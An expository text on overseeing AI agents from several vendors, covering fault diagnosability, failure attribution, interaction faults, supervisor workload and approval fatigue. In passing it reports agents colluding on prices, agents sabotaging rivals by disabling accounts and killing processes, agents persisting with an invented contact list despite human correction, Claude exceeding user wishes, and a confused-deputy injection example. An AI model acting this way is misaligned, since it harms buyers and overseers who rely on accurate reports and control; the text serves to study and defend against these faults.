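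Other assumptions make the question answerable. In *Decentralized Observability of Discrete Event Systems with Synchronizations*, Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu (2017) assume that a coordinator collects the local records before more than a fixed number of events can occur, which leaves a finite number of cases to check. The coordinator must know how many events have occurred, but not which ones. Tripakis and Rudie show that an algorithm can also check whether at least one observer will always be able to tell on its own. Codiagnosability can also be checked, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model. However, each extra observer multiplies Qiu and Kumar's bound on the computation by the number of states in the model of normal behaviour times the number of event types.

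Checking does not necessarily get easier when observers send less information. In *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026), each of two observers sends a single bit, and the combined answer is yes if the bits differ. Whether suitable observers exist is still undecidable. The proof constructs a system in which the observers must give the same bit to any two words that a set of rewriting rules can turn into each other, but different bits to two chosen words. Suitable observers exist exactly when the rules cannot turn one chosen word into the other, and no algorithm can decide that in general. If the combined answer is instead yes when either bit is set, or only when both are, an algorithm can decide whether suitable observers exist. This is a reason to use simple rules in a shared alarm, such as sounding it whenever any vendor's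 monitor detects a fault.

### What carries over to language-model agents

These theorems apply only to systems with a known finite model, and agents built on language models do not come with a usable one. Without such a model, nobody can calculate *n* or certify that the purchasing agent's faults are codiagnosable. Even if someone could, the certificate would no longer be valid once vendor B changed the underlying language model or stopped exporting part of the log. The fault itself is also hard to specify in advance, since few engineers would have listed "reads a dispatch date as an arrival date" as a possible event.

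Even so, if an acceptable history and a harmful one would leave the same records with every vendor, nobody can tell them apart from those records, however the agents work inside. A deployer can check for such pairs before buying, without a complete model, by writing down a harmful history and looking for an acceptable one that would produce the same logs. The deployer can then ask the vendors for a record that would distinguish the two. The theory also still applies to conventional software around the agents. If a payment gateway rejects any payment without a valid approval code, engineers can model the gateway with a few states and ignore how the agent reached its decision.

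Runtime monitoring also doesn't require a model of the agent. It checks a running system's events against a stated rule. When the events are timestamped by different clocks, the check can show that the rule was satisfied, show that it was broken, or be inconclusive. For example, a rule might require payment within ten seconds after approval, with clocks up to two seconds apart. A recorded gap of between two and eight seconds certainly satisfies the rule. A gap of more than twelve seconds certainly breaks it, as does a payment stamped more than two seconds before its approval. Any other timestamps are inconclusive.

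*Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (2026) presents the first algorithm for continuous monitoring of distributed physical systems, such as drone fleets and electrical grids, whose clocks drift apart. The algorithm handles part of signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how measured quantities change over time. It suits the distributor's robots better than the order agent, because positions and speeds, unlike "Wednesday", have agreed units.

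### Finding the step that caused a failure

An investigator may fail to find a cause because a record is missing, as when vendor B's payments carry no approval code. But even complete records do not guarantee an answer. In research on failure attribution, a program gets the full transcript of a failed run and has to name the agent and the step responsible.

Which step caused a failure depends partly on the definition. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. For the gloves, the first definition points to the sales agent's ambiguous "Wednesday" on Monday morning. Correcting the purchasing agent's misreading would also have prevented the failure, but that step came slightly later.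 The second definition points to the two o'clock deadline for cancelling and reordering. The supplier and the distributor need the first answer to fix their agents, and the supervisor needs the second to know how long there is to act.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses two standard measures. Step accuracy is how often a program picks the right step. Agent accuracy is how often the step it picks belongs to the right agent, even if the step is wrong. Random guessing among four equally active agents would score 25% on agent accuracy, but only 2% on step accuracy in a fifty-step transcript.

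Who&When, a widely used benchmark, dates from 2025. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes its 184 failed runs as coming from two agent systems that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. When Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced the benchmark, the best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% in identifying the step where it occurred. Those scores are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. Zhu's *StepFinder* (2026) reports higher step accuracy on the same benchmark than methods that ask a language model to read the transcript, and 79% less computing time than the fastest of them. *DCFA* (2026) reports that existing methods still get worse on long transcripts.

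The benchmark setting is also easier than the distributor's. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) both assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so the transcript has a single order. The agents in the glove order can act at the same time and write to separate logs. Attribution programs also start with a run already marked as failed, whereas the supervisor sees four consoles that show no error.

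Some harm has no decisive step. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 cartons of gloves and five distributors whose purchasing agents usually order 200 each. One week each agent orders 250, as a sensible precaution against a busy month. Cutting any one order back to 200 still leaves a total of 1,200, so correcting a single step would not prevent the shortage. *ASCon* (2026) allows a program to name several faulty agents and several faulty steps, and the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) suggests extending attribution to chains of interacting causes. Naming several agents helps when several of them made mistakes, but here each order was reasonable on its own. Only the total looks wrong, and none of the five distributors has that figure in its records.

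## Faults that arise between agents that each work as designed

An interaction fault is a harmful outcome that several agents produce together even though each works as designed. Examples are the misread "Wednesday" and the glove shortage that five distributors' reasonable orders create.

A vendor's tests tend to miss such faults because the vendor chooses the test conditions, such as a scripted customer, a fixed price list or an otherwise empty warehouse. Good results hold only while real conditions resemble those in the test. When a deployer runs several agents together, each one changes the conditions the others work in. Some requirements also apply only to the combined system, which no vendor tests because no vendor sells it.

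### Feedback loops

In spring 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out why by watching the prices. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

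> 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is a rise of about 27% a day. At that rate prices double roughly every three days, and a book that starts at $134.97 passes $23 million on the 51st day.

If one seller sets its price at *a* times its rival's, and the rival sets its price at *b* times the first seller's, both prices grow exponentially when *ab* is greater than 1 and shrink toward zero when it is less than 1. Neither number alone is enough to predict which will happen. Each rule also made sense for the seller using it. Profnath presumably wanted to offer the cheapest new copy by a small margin. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook had no copy and priced high enough to buy one elsewhere if an order came in. Either program sets one sensible price and stops when tested against a rival whose price never changes.

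The price peaked on 18 April at the figure in Eisen's title. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. Somebody had corrected the price but apparently not the rules, because by 23 April it had risen again to $237.19 (Anderson, 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*). Either seller could have prevented the spiral alone by putting a price ceiling in its program. The sellers also had weeks to notice, whereas the 2010 Flash Crash in US shares took minutes.

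Other loops settle at a harmful level. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each given the same wholesale cost and told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Buyers pay more in such a market, but no single price is high enough to reach a ceiling.

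### Limits that hold for each agent but not in total

The research firm Forrester gives a simple case in *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* A company's policy allows one contact per customer per day. Five agents, each handling a different product line, keep to one contact a day, but they all contact the same customer on the same day. Every agent's log shows compliance. The policy limits each customer's total contacts, but the company applied the limit to each agent separately, which allows five contacts a day.

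The company could divide the allowance without connecting the agents by giving each one day in five on a fixed rota. An agent with an urgent product recall might then wait four days while the others let their turns pass unused. A shared counter that every agent checks before sending is more flexible, but it is harder to build than it looks. Checking the counter and raising it must happen as a single step, or two agents can both read zero and both send. The five products must also identify customers the same way. If one uses email addresses and another phone numbers, the counter treats one person as two.

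Spending limits have the same weakness. Forrester describes a single agent that gets around a $1,000 cap by splitting a $5,000 payment into five, and several purchasing agents with separate caps could do the same by coincidence. Some vendors now tie payments to a business record, such as an invoice number, and allow only one payment per record. This works with any number of agents, as long as they all pay through the same software.

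### Conflicting commands to shared equipment

Mobile networks offer the best measurements of what happens when different vendors' software controls the same equipment. The radio access network is the part that connects phones to base stations. The O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of vendors, network operators and researchers, publishes specifications that let an operator build this part from several vendors' products. A central controller hosts applications called xApps, which adjust the base stations every 10 milliseconds to one second. xApps are agents in the sense used here, although the ones described below are conventional control software, not language models.

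The Alliance distinguishes three kinds of conflict. The definitions here follow *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024), but the warehouse examples are invented.

| Conflict | Definition | In a radio network | At the distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two applications control the same setting | One raises transmit power to improve coverage while another lowers it to save energy | The order agent and the fleet software both reassign the same loading bay |
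| Indirect | They control different settings that affect each other or the same result, and the link is observable | One allocates radio capacity and another sets power; both affect download speed | The purchasing agent sets delivery times and the fleet software sets charging times; both affect how fast robots unload |
| Implicit | As for indirect, but the link is not observable | An application that changes a cell's bandwidth disturbs one that divides capacity between services | Promises of smaller, more frequent deliveries wear out the robots' batteries |

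Researchers disagree about where to draw the last boundary. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) criticises the Alliance's definitions as unclear, and *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) defines an implicit conflict by one setting's influence on another, whether or not anyone can observe that influence. Observability is the more useful test for an overseer, because a monitor can check only the links that someone has listed.

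Brach del Prever and colleagues measured a direct conflict between two applications on a testbed. Running alone, an application that maximised download speed achieved a median of about 4 megabits per second, and an energy-saving application kept use to about 5 of the 50 available blocks of radio capacity. When both ran, the allocation swung between their target values. Speed was about half what the speed application achieved alone, and capacity use was higher than with the energy saver alone, so neither application achieved its goal. Applications with similar goals can also conflict. In other experiments, such conflicts reduced users' download speed by 16%.

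*Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing directly why testing agents separately does not establish that they will work together. One application in the study divides a cell's capacity between three groups of users. It calculates the shares so that their total cannot exceed 100%, and it never did in 276 control cycles on real hardware. The researchers then added a scheduler that guaranteed 40% of the cell to one phone in each group. The cell could meet any one of these guarantees, but together they came to 120%, and each exceeded its group's share. In 17 minutes, with no mitigation, a detector recorded 147 direct conflicts, 49 indirect ones and 11 that met its definition of implicit.

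The researchers designed the scenario to produce conflicts, so these counts do not measure how often they occur in real networks. They also caution that varying traffic alone could have produced the 11 implicit events. Their detector compared commands and did not measure whether any phone's service suffered.

Mitigation helps to a limited extent. In *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) simulated 13 base stations and 117 devices, with one application issuing commands to raise transmit power for coverage and another issuing commands to lower it. They compared letting every command through, always favouring the coverage application, and using their own triage method. The triage method predicts the signal strength that the combined commands would produce, with a margin of error. If even the low end of that range is above the operator's threshold,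 both commands go through. If even the high end is below the threshold, the method makes the power cut smaller. If the threshold falls within the range, the method withholds the cut and waits for at most two half-second cycles.

| Policy | Throughput (Mbit/s) | Energy (joules) | Decision points with too weak a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Coverage always wins | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
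| Triage | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

Letting both applications act freely used the most energy, even though one of them was designed to save energy. Triage did best on all three measures, but the signal was still too weak at more than half the decision points. In *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) tested an existing mitigation scheme with real radio transmissions and found that it reduced the variability of download speeds by 78%.

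These methods depend on a controller that receives every command and can hold one back. The distributor has no such controller between its order agent, purchasing agent and robots, and it could not route the supplier's agent through one.

Language-model agents can also escalate a conflict. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program on one shared machine, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes. The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. This goes beyond a pure interaction fault because nobody designed the sabotage, but it began with three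 ordinary instructions that could not all be carried out.

### Words that mean different things to different vendors

In the glove order, vendor C can test whether its sales agent quotes the date in the supplier's schedule, and vendor B can test whether its purchasing agent files the date it receives. Both tests pass because each vendor wrote its own meaning of "Wednesday" into its test.

Structured messages solve part of the problem. For the contractor's trip to Sydney, Reid and colleagues would replace the chatbot's free-text request with a form. The booking agent would find the departure airport field empty, then stop and ask. A misunderstood field is harder to spot than an empty one, so the form also needs definitions that both vendors follow, such as "the day the goods reach the buyer's dock".

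Even a numerical setting can be interpreted in different ways. Sinha and colleagues set a "maximum" share of capacity for each group of users, but use exceeded it in 13% of readings in a short, quieter period and 39% in a longer, busier one. They concluded that the base-station software treated the maximum as a weighting rather than a hard ceiling. An application whose developer assumed a hard ceiling would have passed its tests on a base station that enforced one.

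The meaning of a term can also shift while a system is running. Reid and colleagues describe agents that adapt to one another's use of a term until it no longer matches what the person who set the task intended. Tests before deployment cannot detect this shift because it has not happened yet.

### Errors and malicious instructions that agents pass along

An agent's mistake is an ordinary fault, but its spread depends on how the agents interact. It becomes a problem for the whole system when the next agent accepts it as fact. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a chain in which one agent plans, another executes and a third criticises. A flawed plan in the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

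A case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system, shows how agents can reinforce one another's errors. In mid-2025, four of these agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues, the four agents searched for the list for four days and each spent more than eight hours on the task, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

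Malicious instructions can travel the same way. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Suppose a message to the distributor's order agent contains the false sentence "the supervisor has released this order without payment". The order agent cannot release goods, but it copies the sentence into its notes for the warehouse. The fleet software accepts instructions from the order agent, so it loads the pallet. Vendor A's tests correctly showed that its agent cannot release goods, and vendor D's tests correctly showed that its software accepts instructions only from approved senders. An attacker can also deliberately split a harmful task between agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Jones and colleagues in which two individually safe models, used together,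 accomplished harmful tasks that neither could reliably do alone.

### The same base model behind several brands

If two vendors build their agents on the same language model, the agents will tend to share blind spots. They will also tend to make the same choices, which can cause trouble even when each choice is sensible.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect with two services, A and B. At one point nine agents remain, and A can complete six jobs and B two. The agents have identical prompts, cannot see one another's choices and have all just received evidence that A is working. If all nine choose A, six jobs finish and B goes unused. A coordinator could split the agents so that eight jobs finish. Even if each agent chose at random, with a 0.81 probability of picking A, 7.29 jobs would finish on average. In the runs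 where every agent chose A, each had responded reasonably to the evidence, but the group finished fewer jobs than this random choice would have on average.

Anthropic saw similar crowding among Claude agents. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of a shared software project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents managing job queues for a system with limited capacity flooded it with up to 30 automated requests a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different instructions and histories and will not all be Claude.

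Buying from vendors that use different models reduces this risk but does not remove the others. In the AI Village case, the agents ran on models from different companies, but the invented list still spread.

### Experiments with teams of language-model agents

Mert Cemri and colleagues published the first widely used classification of these failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They identified 14 types of failure in runs of seven multi-agent systems and sorted them into poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of results. The models they studied are now old, and each system came from a single development team, so the study did not cover agents from competing vendors. More recent experiments compare teams of agents with a single agent doing the same work, which can show how much harm dividing the task does.

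In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people but share a resource. Their 77 scenarios involved a computing budget, a software release queue, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. In each, they compared a single agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one per user. When the agents could exchange messages, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value from the computing budget, against 64% for the single agent. For the release queue, the figures were 81% and 92%.

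Teams often failed even though one of their agents had the necessary information. At the clinic, the researchers scattered the facts about urgent patients across several calls. In 70% of these cases, Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked any patient displaced, compared with 85% for the single agent. In 80% of the teams' missed cases, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Timing mattered more in the group orders. One user's special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent committed to the order before reading the message.

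The remedies worked, but each was specific to its setting. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for trying again. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95% across all scenarios, above the single agent's 84%. The operator of a shared platform, unlike its users, can impose such a rule on every agent.

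Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams of agents with a common goal. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. A single agent usually favoured catching cases. A team of one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one module, gave this much less priority. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's.

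The difference between single agents and teams arose partly because the team's agents kept to their assigned modules. They were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did discover it. In a regression, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference. Reviews and a group chat did not reliably help, but a written safety specification combined with one agent responsible for the whole program's safety did.

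Results for a single agent did not predict the team's results well. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of five models on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on a news recommendation task. The cause of the gap was also less clear in the news task, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of it for only one model.

Neither study shows how a mixed team behaves. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, with one model per team. Paliskara and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba but report results for one model at a time. Mixing models might reduce shared mistakes or add misunderstandings. AI Village did mix vendors, but it is a single case without a comparison group.

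### Whether joint testing would catch them

Many of these faults are ordinary integration bugs, which appear as soon as somebody tests the components together. Running the booksellers' programs against each other for two days would have shown the price rising by 27% a day. One test customer would have exposed the five contacts, and one trial delivery would have exposed the meaning of "Wednesday". In the sepsis experiment, too, much of the teams' failure came from nobody testing the complete program.

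A joint test of the agents needs the versions and settings that will run in practice, and a realistic copy of whatever the agents share, such as stock, prices or equipment, so that mistakes do no damage. Somebody must also write down what counts as failure for the whole system. If five agents each send the same customer one message, they will all pass unless the test includes the rule "one contact per customer".

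Brach del Prever and colleagues note that their speed and energy applications may behave alike when the network is quiet, so a test at low load could miss the conflict between them. Language-model agents can also act differently on each run, so Paliskara and colleagues normally ran each scenario 20 times. A single pass through 74 scenarios with an Opus 5 team processed about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments by which model providers usually measure and charge for use. Including the other arrangements, one pass took 5.4 billion tokens and about 370 hours when run in sequence.

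The test results then go out of date. If a company has 12 agents and vendors change each one's model or instructions four times a year, the combined system changes almost once a week. The distributor could still test its own order agent, purchasing agent and robots together if vendors A, B and D supplied test versions and gave notice of changes, both of which it can require in its contracts.

The distributor cannot do the same with the supplier's sales agent, because it has no right to a test copy and testing against the live agent would mean placing real orders. It could build a stand-in, but the stand-in would share its engineers' assumptions. They would naturally program it to use "Wednesday" for the day the gloves arrive, and the test would pass. The supplier could agree to a joint trial, but it may have hundreds of other customers whose agents affect the same stock. A full test of the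 glove shortage would need all five distributors' purchasing agents, which would show each distributor how its rivals buy.

Radio networks may offer a workable model. The PACIFISTA system of Brach del Prever and colleagues tests each application separately in a sandbox, records its statistical behaviour and uses the records to predict which combinations will conflict. This avoids testing every combination, but it relies on knowing which settings affect which results. Sultana and colleagues ran their trial in one of the O-RAN industry's open testing centres. A network operator can refuse to install an application that has not passed through such checks, and an online marketplace could similarly require them for the agents it admits. When companies share no platform or agreement, nobody can impose this requirement. Their agents are then first tested together in live operation, where only population-level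 monitoring, which tracks the agents' combined behaviour, could reveal the fault.

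## How much one person can follow across several vendors' consoles

If the agents' first joint test is live operation, the shift supervisor is the distributor's best chance of catching the glove shortage before Thursday. A supervisor who has worked there for years may have knowledge the agents lack, such as that the supplier's depot is two days' drive away, and may find a Wednesday delivery odd and phone to ask. The vendors' consoles help with part of this work. Vendor D's console, designed for warehouse robots, probably shows a stuck robot more clearly than a general dashboard would. But the supervisor has to learn each console separately and is the only person who connects the information they show.

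### How many agents one person can attend to

Researchers in human-robot interaction call the number of robots that one person can run effectively "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the user needs to get it working acceptably again. A robot that needs 2 minutes of attention and then runs alone for 10 takes up 2 of every 12 minutes, so one person can serve six of them in turn:

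> fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 10 / 2 + 1 = 6

Suppose the agents come from different vendors, and the person needs an extra minute each time to open the right console and remember what that agent was doing. Interaction time rises to 3 minutes, and fan-out falls to 10/3 + 1, or about 4. For fan-out to return to 6, the agents would have to run alone for 15 minutes instead of 10.

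Agents also wait for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the interaction time. A drone may wait because its operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost track and not noticed that it needs help. If each agent in the example waits two minutes on average, fan-out drops to 10/(3 + 2) + 1 = 3. In a simulation with four drones per operator, including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track. The predicted capacity was still 36% lower when the automation handled nearly everything and operators managed by exception.

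Even these figures are upper limits, because someone supervising the full fan-out number has no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within 70% lowers the limit from six agents to about four, or to three with the extra minute for changing consoles. With that minute included, four agents would keep the distributor's supervisor busy 92% of the time, before counting any waiting.

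The supervisor also has to guess how long each agent can safely run alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage by itself from how long its supervisor thinks it can. In an experiment testing this model, the two most common models of fan-out both overestimated how many robots a person could handle. The less accurate the supervisor's estimate of a robot's time alone, the further the number falls short of the prediction. If a vendor updates an agent without notice, the time it can run alone may change while the supervisor keeps using the old estimate.

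The basic formula assumes that agents are alike and independent, so it doesn't hold when they affect one another. If the supervisor corrects the delivery date in the purchasing agent's record, they must also correct the order agent's promise and the fleet's bay booking, so one interaction creates two more. Neglect time is also hard to apply to interaction faults, because it ends when an agent's own performance drops below a threshold. In the glove order, no agent's performance drops, so by this measure the supervisor could ignore all four agents until Thursday.

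Fan-out therefore estimates how many agents a person can keep working, which may be more than the person can check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. That number will depend on the work and on how serious an error would be.

### Modes and alarms that differ between vendors

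A mode is a setting that changes what the same command or display means. In 1995 Nadine Sarter and David Woods described how pilots of highly automated airliners lost track of which mode was active, partly because the automation could change modes without a direct command. Mode confusion probably contributed to a 1992 crash near Strasbourg that killed 87 people. Investigators thought it likely that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had the autopilot in a mode where the same digits meant a much steeper descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

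Coding agents already differ in this way. In Anthropic's Claude Code, "auto mode" means that a program called a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions and sorts them into safe and risky. OpenAI's Codex has a similar setting called "Auto-review". Claude Code can also leave auto mode by itself and go back to asking the user, which happens after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At the distributor, "automatic" might mean "acts without asking" on vendor A's console and "drafts an order and waits" on vendor B's. A supervisor who confused the two could leave the purchasing agent waiting for approval all morning.

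Alarms pose a similar problem, but industry has numerical limits for them. The standard ANSI/ISA-18.2 and the guide EEMUA 191, both written for process plants such as refineries, set these limits per operator. About one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable, two is roughly the most an operator can manage over a long period, and more than ten is an alarm flood. Two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before an explosion there in 1994.

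Four consoles together can produce an alarm flood even if no single console does. Three alarms on each in ten minutes make twelve for the supervisor, and one late lorry might trigger all of them. Vendors also set their own priorities. ISA-18.2 suggests giving the highest priority to only about 5% of alarms, but vendor D may mark every stopped robot as critical while vendor A raises no alarm for a doubtful delivery promise. Limits designed for refineries are only a rough guide for AI agents, but the distributor should copy the practice of counting alarms per person, so somebody has to add up the alarms from all four consoles.

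### Why reviewers approve harmful actions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without checking them. Approval fatigue is the tendency to check requests less carefully as they pile up. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that figure alone is weak evidence of either, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

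A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who approve prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Even so, the testers refused too few dangerous commands for approval prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

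Approval prompts are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt such as "Book 250 cartons, Wednesday: approve?" also states the action without its effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a reviewer needs may lie outside the action under review.

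A deployer should also be careful about treating past approvals as preferences. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Software that learned from those clicks would permanently grant permissions that nobody had considered.

Reviewers can miss faults even when they actively check the work. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected AI agents' output, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

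### An experiment with several agents at once

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, studied developers who run several coding agents in parallel. They first interviewed 14 experienced users, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at a time. The interviewees spread windows across their screens and looked for spinning icons that had stopped. They most consistently missed agents' questions and errors, the signals that needed the fastest response.

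The researchers then built a tool that plans the work, summarises each agent's log and flags agents that need attention. They tested it on 16 other developers, who each worked on two projects, one with the tool and one without, and had 20 minutes per project to complete six small programming jobs.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished, out of six (average) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
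| Developers who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Jobs finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |

The developers worked 63% faster with the tool and handled about one more agent, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They also did not have to review the code, so the experiment does not show whether they would have caught more mistakes. Twenty minutes is too short to reveal much fatigue, and all the agents came from one product, GitHub Copilot. A supervisor with four vendors' agents would probably gain more from a shared dashboard, but it would be harder to build.

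### Sending the reviewer fewer and better requests

One remedy is to rank requests by risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. A survey of approval designs, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), found that screening by risk was the only design that could offer both low fatigue and high security, but found no product that used it. Claude Code's auto mode comes close, letting the agent read files and edit those in the current project freely while sending riskier actions to a classifier.

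The classifier does worse on subtler cases than on the planted commands. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. A routine order for 250 cartons of gloves would score low on almost any scale that rates actions one at a time.

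When several agents have questions, somebody must also decide which to answer first. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search records, get on with other work or ask a shared human. They prove that no rule based only on each agent's own situation is always optimal, because the effect of answering one question depends on which other agents are waiting. Their method calculates how much each pair of tasks delay each other by sharing the person, and uses those delays to choose the next question. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

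The model also shows when an agent should stop searching and ask a human. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. To use this method, the distributor would need a controller with data on each agent's remaining work and its chances of finding an answer, and vendors A, B and D would have to supply that data. The method reduces delay and other burdens, but it assumes that the human always answers correctly.

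### Helping the reviewer notice faults

An interaction graph shows tasks or agents as points and the connections between them as lines. ParallelPilot includes one that shows which jobs depend on each other or change the same file. Developers rated their understanding of these dependencies at 5.5 out of 7 with the tool and 3.4 without it. For the gloves, a graph could link the clinics' order, the purchase and the bay booking, but it would not show the misread date unless it included the carrier's booking.

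A display could instead list each agent's assumptions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface for checking an agent's work, using annotations prepared by people that software would eventually generate. It suggests that automated judges could track assumptions and completed requirements, but warns that they may make mistakes. Attackers could also misuse summaries. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates summaries that look harmless but are designed to exploit reviewers' automation bias.

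Planting errors, as Anthropic's study did, measures whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports do the same with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. The practice may also improve detection by making targets less rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

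Planting a single dangerous command tests only whether a supervisor reads requests. The distributor should also plant mismatches between consoles, such as a delivery listed for Wednesday on one and Friday on another. It would need the vendors' help to keep the agents from seeing the false entries, and it should not run drills during busy periods, when they could distract the supervisor from a real fault.

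AI assistants can read far more of the record than a person can. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compares five AI supervisors that watched other agents' work live and could interrupt it. The two best, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 29.1 and 27.5 points for damage prevented, minus a penalty for interruptions. The supervisors also raised false alarms on 8% to 18% of successful runs, depending on which model did the work.

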